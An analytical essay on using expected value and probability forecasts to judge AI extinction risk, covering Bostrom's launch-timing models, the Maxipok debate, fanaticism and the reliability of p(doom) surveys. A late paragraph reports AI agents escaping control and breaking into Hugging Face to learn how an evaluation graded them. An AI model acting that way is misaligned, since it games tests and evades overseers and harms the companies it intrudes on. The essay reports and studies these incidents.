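Given a probability of catastrophe, we can use expected value to estimate how much reducing the risk is worth. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while still unsure how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

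The calculation is 0.001 × 8.3 billion people = 8.3 million. It works if "0.1%" means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is 830,000. On the first reading, Gowers does not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 30%, because reducing either by a tenth of a point saves the same expected number of lives. Someone still has to estimate how much difference the mathematicians would make, which may be as hard as estimating the risk.

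Gowers counts only people alive now, and counting future generations makes the figures enormous. In a 2013 paper that the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the claim follows if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸.

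Reasoning of this kind led Bostrom to a rule of thumb called Maxipok. It tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, rejects the rule with a counterexample. Terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for ever. If the future is worth 100 without the government, then:

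- without the government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with the government, the expected value is 1 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the government, which is the worse option. The general formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* splits an action's benefit into a part from changing the chance of survival and a part from changing how good survival would be. Here the first is +1 and the second is −5.

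Maxipok would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then only the odds between the two would matter. Bostrom has suggested that good civilisations might tend to converge on the best path. The Forethought paper replies that a permanent dictator could be indifferent to what is right, and that rival groups might divide the future's resources. It concludes that reducing existential risk is still important, but that people should also try to influence the values and institutions that may become permanent this century. The paper rejects Maxipok by calculating expected value more carefully, so its criticism does not apply to expected value itself.

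### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers expected value only for people alive today. He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be in their interest. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision whether to have a dangerous operation.

The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. With superintelligence, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

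If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a higher life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971

On these assumptions, launching beats never launching at any risk below about 97%. Raising life expectancy without a launch from 40 years to 43 only lowers this threshold to 96.9%. The threshold is high because a successful launch extends life so much. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. In the model, every survivor gets the longer life. If only one in ten did and the rest lived out their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%.

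The second model adds the option of waiting to launch while researchers make the technology safer. It assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save no more people than would die waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. After 9.4 years it is about 19%. Another year's work would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would have survived a launch. The two effects roughly cancel, so the best time to launch is after 9.4 years.

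Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
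| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if it does not reduce the risk, and a short wait is enough if the risk falls quickly. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

These results depend heavily on how people value distant years. Economists often discount the future, counting each later year for a little less than the one before. With a discount rate of 3%, the expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years and the expected 40 years about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97% to 44%. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%.

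In a more elaborate model, the pace of safety research varies. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, and then to run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk that the launch kills everyone falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, until the end of the second stage. By then the risk would have fallen to about 10% or 26%, respectively. In a further version, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers run imperfect safety tests as they work. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which helps only if whoever is in charge will act on the results.

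Bostrom sums up the lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely. He doesn't present this as a policy recommendation. The models assume that someone can choose the launch date, and they leave out future generations and most side effects of a pause, such as driving research into secret or military programmes. The best date also varies from person to person, since the old and the sick gain from an early launch while the young have more time to wait.

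*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses a similar question about a single AI laboratory, where the drawback of waiting is the danger from systems the laboratory has already built. A month's pause is worth it if a month of research removes more danger from the rest of the project than those systems pose during that month. The paper's simplest calculation assumes that the laboratory resumes where it left off, which would be false if it acquired more computing power while it waited.

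### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that the probability x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The same calculation then applies to a plan to kill 97% of humanity for certain and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would call this plan monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think it better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children.

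Bostrom replies to this objection that the simple model shows when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. That is a fair description of the model, but he writes in the paper's abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He also says that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery with equal chances still leaves the winners and losers very unequal. He thereby concedes that life expectancy doesn't settle the matter. The difference between killing people and letting progress continue is also a better defense of a government that declines to ban superintelligence than of the company that switches it on.

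Many philosophers would rule out the plan with a side-constraint, a moral rule that forbids certain acts however much good they would do. People can then maximise expected value among the remaining acts. But a rule against killing is hard to apply to risk. Every driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian, so the rule has to permit small risks and forbid large ones, and people need probabilities to tell them apart.

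Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also care about what happens after they die. He thinks most people would reject as absurd even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives. He suggests that it roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren, but this argument cannot apply to people who do not exist yet.

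A small change to the simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people value the whole future of humanity after them as much as F extra years of their own lives, and suppose humanity would have that future without superintelligence. Launching is then better only if

(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

If F is 0, the threshold is the familiar 97%. If people value humanity's future as much as they value 1,400 extra years of life, the threshold is 49%. At 14,000 years it is about 9%, and at 140,000 it is about 1%. Bostrom has said he would not endorse the present-people view all things considered, and he defends the paper as a study of one part of a more complicated morality.

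### Risk aversion

Someone can also refuse Bostrom's gamble because they dislike gambling with their life. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

Expected utility theory can explain this if extra years are worth less the more of them a person has. Bostrom tests this idea using a typical figure from health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years are then about 14 times as good as 40, instead of 35 times. In the simple comparison, this lowers the highest risk worth taking only from 97% to 93%. To refuse a 10% risk on these grounds, a person would have to think that 40 more years are over 90% as good as 1,400.

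Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup, which is full after about seventy years. He suspects that this view appeals to people because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

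The philosopher Lara Buchak puts caution into the rule for combining probabilities and utilities. In her theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and gives the chance of something better a weight r(p), which may be smaller than the probability p. For a gamble with two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, Buchak's rule is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of saving 100 lives counts as 25 lives instead of 50. With that weighting and no other changes, Bostrom's threshold drops to 83%. Buchak's rule violates the independence axiom because the weight of an outcome depends on what else might happen. Its defenders have to explain why that isn't a mistake.

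This kind of caution strengthens Gowers's argument. If the chance of survival rises from 99% to 99.1%, its square rises by almost 0.2 percentage points, so someone who weights probabilities this way would value the improvement about twice as highly as an ordinary maximiser would.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of saving 10²⁰. The second option has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁰ = 100,000 lives, a hundred times that of the first. Someone who maximises expected value and values all lives equally must therefore let the thousand die for a chance far smaller than that of winning a national lottery, which philosophers call fanaticism. This reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice if someone imagines a large enough benefit, and nobody could check a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ against experience.

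An older puzzle, the St Petersburg game, has the same structure. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on). The expected payout is therefore infinite, but few people would pay even $100 to play.

One answer is to ignore any chance below some cutoff. But a factory that ignored every hazard with a probability below one in a million could ignore a thousand of them, whose combined probability might be almost one in a thousand. Another answer is risk-weighting. With r(p) = p², the long shot above is worth only 10⁻³⁰ × 10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ lives, so the thousand people come first. But if the prize grows to 10³⁴ lives, the long shot is worth 10,000 lives and comes first again.

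A firmer answer is that value has an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes theories on which more well-being always makes the world better, but by less and less as total value approaches a ceiling. For example, suppose the value of saving n lives is n/(n + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people is then worth about 10⁻⁷. Saving 10²⁰ people is worth almost 1, so a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of saving them is worth about 10⁻¹⁵, a hundred million times less than saving the 1,000 for certain.

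The Forethought paper illustrates the appeal of a limit with a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and peacefully on a restored Earth. By common sense, no better future would justify giving this one up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of reaching the better one. But a limit has odd consequences. If the formula above applies to everyone who exists, saving a thousand people matters about 10,000 times less in a universe that already contains a trillion other happy people, even if that trillion live in another galaxy.

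How far fanaticism affects an argument about AI depends on which probability the argument uses. Carlsmith's 5% is not tiny, but the chance that one researcher's career prevents a catastrophe may be very small, and anyone who multiplies that chance by 10¹⁶ future lives is close to the fanatic's position. Gowers's calculation avoids this because it counts only people alive today.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

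Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticizes the values used in expected-value calculations. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that many people who develop AI are drawn to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total of pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. If AI systems become sentient and get more pleasure per watt than humans do, that total could be highest in a world without humans. Hendrycks points out that Bostrom's research institute sometimes distinguished the risk to all Earth-originating intelligent life from the risk to humans. If contented machines replaced us, only the second disaster would have happened.

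Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but he worries that they might risk it. If voters decided to keep AI systems under permanent human control, for example, a utilitarian who expected the machines to create more well-being might be tempted to set them free. He calls the influence of utilitarianism an "insider threat" that the US government should eventually block. He offers only thin evidence of how common such views are. He relies on some senior staff's personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with morally superior machines replacing us.

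In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter says that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, since AI systems may feel nothing, may suffer, or may build a bad future. The same commenter objects that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because people dislike its conclusions, though slave owners would have disliked them too. Another commenter adds that a misaligned superintelligence would not pursue anyone's well-being, so even people who want machines to inherit the world need to solve alignment first.

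These are good reasons for a utilitarian not to hand over control now. They might no longer hold if researchers could show that AI systems were sentient, happy and well aligned, and Hendrycks is right that total utilitarianism could then favour replacing us. But maximising expected value doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow a maximiser to give human survival as much weight as they like.

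Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. The forum commenters object that this might permit sexism and racism, because people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism. One commenter reads a table in the Eigenism paper as giving the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

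## The objection that the probabilities are unreliable

Carlsmith based the probabilities in his calculation on his own judgment, and Bostrom tried a range of probabilities without defending any of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can yet do much better, and that governments should not restrict AI based on such numbers.

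They object to using the existing forecasts about AI to justify public policy, because they think the forecasts have too little support, though that support could in principle improve. They largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately.

### What governments have to justify

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, because a probability isn't credible without it. A government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race does not, since anyone can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable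 people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download. People and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger.

The principle is hard to apply without some standard for when a belief has enough support. Reasonable people also disagree about how fast a new virus will spread, and governments have to act before the disagreement ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is that a forecaster should be able to persuade a sceptic, which they think is possible only with past cases, a theory, or a personal judgment backed by a good track record.

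### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a reference class is a matter of degree. When forecasters considered a Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015, no country had left it before. But Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied forecasters for twenty years, points out that they could compare an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

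Some forecasters use such reference classes anyway. *Forecasting AI Overview* describes an estimate that starts from historical catastrophes and extinctions and is then adjusted for what is special about AI. That is better than starting from nothing, but the result depends mostly on the adjustment.

Even plentiful data can be of little help in estimating the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a curve called a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the curve has to be extended across seven more. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness also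 varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over that distance a change of 1 in the exponent changes the estimate by a factor of ten million.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the energy of an impact to its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers base their estimates of the computing needed for human-level AI on how much computing the brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the astronomers', and the estimates don't show whether people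 would lose control of AI.

A reader of the essay raised a further problem that better data would not solve. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one, and a government can then work out how much deflection would reduce that risk. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies routinely make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) of 10% therefore doesn't show which precautions the forecaster expects, or how far any particular law would reduce the risk.

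### Surveys and tournaments

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The most careful attempt to collect these judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds, and they could win money for persuasive arguments.

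AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. A quarter of them said 1% or more, and a quarter said close to zero. A fairly worried expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster therefore differed by a factor of at least 100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

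The participants were not a random sample. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out. People who expected more danger from AI also tended to expect more from nuclear weapons and disease, so their general outlook may partly explain their answers. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wiped out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster.

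The wording of the question can matter even more. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, as one of the institute's staff suggested, but the effect is so large that it is risky to assume so.

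The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round held in May and June 2026, when AI experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They made separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

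| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not updates of the XPT's 3%, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction, and each row assumes a particular pace of progress. A world with slow progress might be safer for other reasons, such as AI being intrinsically harder to build, so the fivefold gap by 2100 does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth.

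People who quote p(doom) figures often lose such details. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists published figures ranging from "above 0%" for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk was responding to the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put p(doom) at over 10% for "the next decade". The article then gives his deadline as 2030, which would make the forecast far more alarming.

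Individual estimates can also change a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered an estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a government that had acted on the earlier figure might regret not waiting.

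### Asking the machines

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports results from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

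AI forecasters are good at ordinary questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a tournament of about fifty questions in which humans took the first two places and an AI took third. The essay concludes that the best AIs and the best humans are too close to rank. It expresses less confidence about long-term or very strange questions, where there is little record to check. Two AI forecasters gave a treaty to slow AI development a 1% and a 2.2% chance, but the essay still expresses hope for such a treaty, which its author's movement is working for.

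Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI agree closely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and set no deadline. Kauk asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. At default settings, the median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

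If the models' errors were independent, their agreement would be impressive. Their answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so the average of 241 independent estimates would have a standard error of only 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points. But the models learned from much of the same text, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. When every pair of n estimates has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as this many independent estimates:

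n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, the models provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to fewer than ten. Nobody can measure the true correlation between their errors, because nobody knows the right answer, but it is probably high.

The agreement is therefore better evidence of the models' shared sources than of the risk. A person who cites the 10% in support of the experts may only be repeating the experts' own estimates. Kauk does report one pattern that simple copying would not obviously produce. Costlier models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Greater capability may improve a model's estimate of the danger, or the more capable models may have been trained on different texts or in different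 ways. Extra reasoning hardly changed the best guess but raised the upper end of the plausible range that models gave.

Shared errors are also a problem for panels of humans. Averaging works well when some people guess too high and others too low. If most people who study human extinction from AI took up the subject because they already feared it, averaging more of their estimates will not correct the bias.

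### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

A forecaster with no theory can still cite a good record. But by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, and the participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests, one each in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

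Scoring rules measure such misses. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0. For the olympiad, the superforecasters' forecast scores ln 0.023 = −3.77 and the experts' scores ln 0.086 = −2.45, while a forecast of 50% would have scored −0.69. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower Brier scores are better, and the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

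The four misses are weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. They have some bearing on it, because the superforecasters expected slower progress and the 2026 panel thought that faster progress would make catastrophe more likely. But all four concern one trend, so they are closer to one failed test than to four. Over all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither typically beat a formula that extended current trends. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risk.

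Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a better forecasting record would make the probabilities much more credible. If someone with a good record of predicting elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting alien landings. For the same reason, correctly predicting an olympiad result is only weak evidence of skill at predicting whether humans will lose control of AI.

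### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is impossible to tell from an ordinary track record that a forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, but it would take a very long time to see this from their scores.

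Let ε be G's minimum probability, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events that are less likely than this, and even there F's expected advantage is small. Averaged over all events, it is on the order of ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. Luck makes each forecaster's average score vary by about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts, so F's advantage stands out only when N is on the order of 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ with the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² with the Brier score.

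Much of this luck comes from an assumption that F and G answer different questions, so that one of them may simply get more predictable ones. A tournament can give both the same questions. They then tie exactly whenever the true probability is at least 1%, and only the long shots separate them. With the logarithmic score, F's lead per question has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance that is also about ε²/4. After N questions, F should lead by Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of ε√N/2. To give F a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

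Nε²/4 = 1.645 × ε√N/2

N ≈ 10.8/ε²

When ε is 0.01, this is about 108,000 questions. With the Brier score, the mean lead is about ε³/3 and its variance is about ε⁴/3, which gives about 8/ε², or 81,000 questions. About 100,000 questions would be enough.

In a set of 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events happen. F gains roughly 5 points on the events that don't happen and loses about 2.5 on those that do, so it leads by 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. A set of this size is one-thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure, but it is still impractical, since the largest tournament of its kind had 172 questions.

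A better test would use only long shots, because the other 99,000 questions don't help detect the exaggeration. About 1,000 questions would be enough, and fewer if the exaggeration is extreme. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events undetectable. They could still appeal to their alien example, since a test on hundreds of everyday long shots would not show whether G also exaggerates the danger from AI.

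Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the XPT also paid people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid-19 policies. The XPT participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. But once the medians are public, future participants can do well by guessing that others will stay close to those figures, and the estimates may converge without anyone having learned more about the risks.

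### What Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since

Since 2024 the two have written less about the probabilities and more about policy. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic intervention. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what remains unpredictable is due to chance. AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best humans and are still improving, so the next few forecasting tournaments will test this prediction.

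In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a policy is more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, if it acts on harms that have not yet appeared, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule out precaution, and they consider voluntary safety tests before a model's release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They are much more sceptical of attempts to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, because competitors can match the leading models within months.

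A series of incidents followed in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a position between those who see a crisis of alignment and those who see an ordinary security problem. They did not respond directly to Hubinger's figure of over 10%, as The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) notes. They argued that safety cannot depend on alignment alone, and that society also needs monitoring, defensive uses of AI and the ability to recover from attacks. This argument does not depend on any particular p(doom), which is consistent with their 2024 advice to choose policies that help across a wide range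 of estimates.

### What rough numbers are good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that even a poor estimate can be useful if people revise it in public. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Commentators at the time used phrases such as "probably won't", while readers of the forecasts could see how likely the crowd thought an invasion was and whether that estimate was rising or falling.

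People can also use numbers to find out what they disagree about. Suppose a sceptic gives AI extinction a 0.1% chance and a worried colleague gives it 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid in the next few years, and would raise the 0.1% to 2% if it happened. The colleague thinks such an attack is 80% likely and would raise the 10% only to 10.2%. They now know that the attack would surprise the sceptic much more than the colleague. If it doesn't happen in that time, the colleague should drop to 9.2% to stay consistent, since 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%.

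These are good uses of forecasts, but they mostly help people who want to understand a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor object instead to officials treating the 10% as a finding. They give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

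Harford has a related complaint, that exchanging p(doom) figures may do little to improve decisions. People also make forecasts to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company had not considered that people might get that power from laptops and game consoles. A government with an accurate p(doom) would likewise not know which disaster to prepare for.

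Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check. But a forecast also has to be about something that matters. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought that passing exams was little evidence that AI could replace workers, let alone overpower humanity.

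### Unreliable in which direction?

If nobody knows the probability, it could be higher or lower than the published estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that it is lower. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause, and many forecasters belong to communities that worry about extinction. They mention that some biases might work the other way but leave those aside, because they think people who use high estimates to argue for restricting others should carry the burden of proof.

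One reader pointed out that the essay also claims that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a judgment about the same unprecedented event, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts it is meant to replace. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the 2025 essay, describes a more careful version of the argument, in which drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But if it does not, failing to take those measures might be worse. Deciding who has to make the case for a law doesn't establish how dangerous AI is, and it has little bearing on a philanthropist or scientist who wants to work on safety without restricting anyone. Gowers sees the uncertainty itself as a reason for more people to think about the danger, because the stakes are so high.

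Uncertainty alone does not justify a high probability, however. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People can be ignorant of a subject and still be right to think a particular disaster very unlikely.

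Someone who thinks 10% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the right estimate should have a credence of about 5%, the average of the two. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that scoring rules push forecasters towards the higher end of their range in this way, and that a median might better express what they believe. But the average is the right figure for calculating expected value, and it stays high unless the forecaster becomes quite confident that 10% is wrong. At odds of nine to one against 10%, the average is still about 1%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much weight to give the most alarming arguments, which no survey can settle.

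### Smaller disasters as tests

No living person can score an extinction forecast, but it may be possible to test the ideas behind it on smaller events. Harford sees this as an advantage of the AI forecasters' project, which covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds as well as global catastrophes. In the 2026 panel, experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They also thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come by 2035 as later, which implies a chance of roughly 31% in the next nine years.

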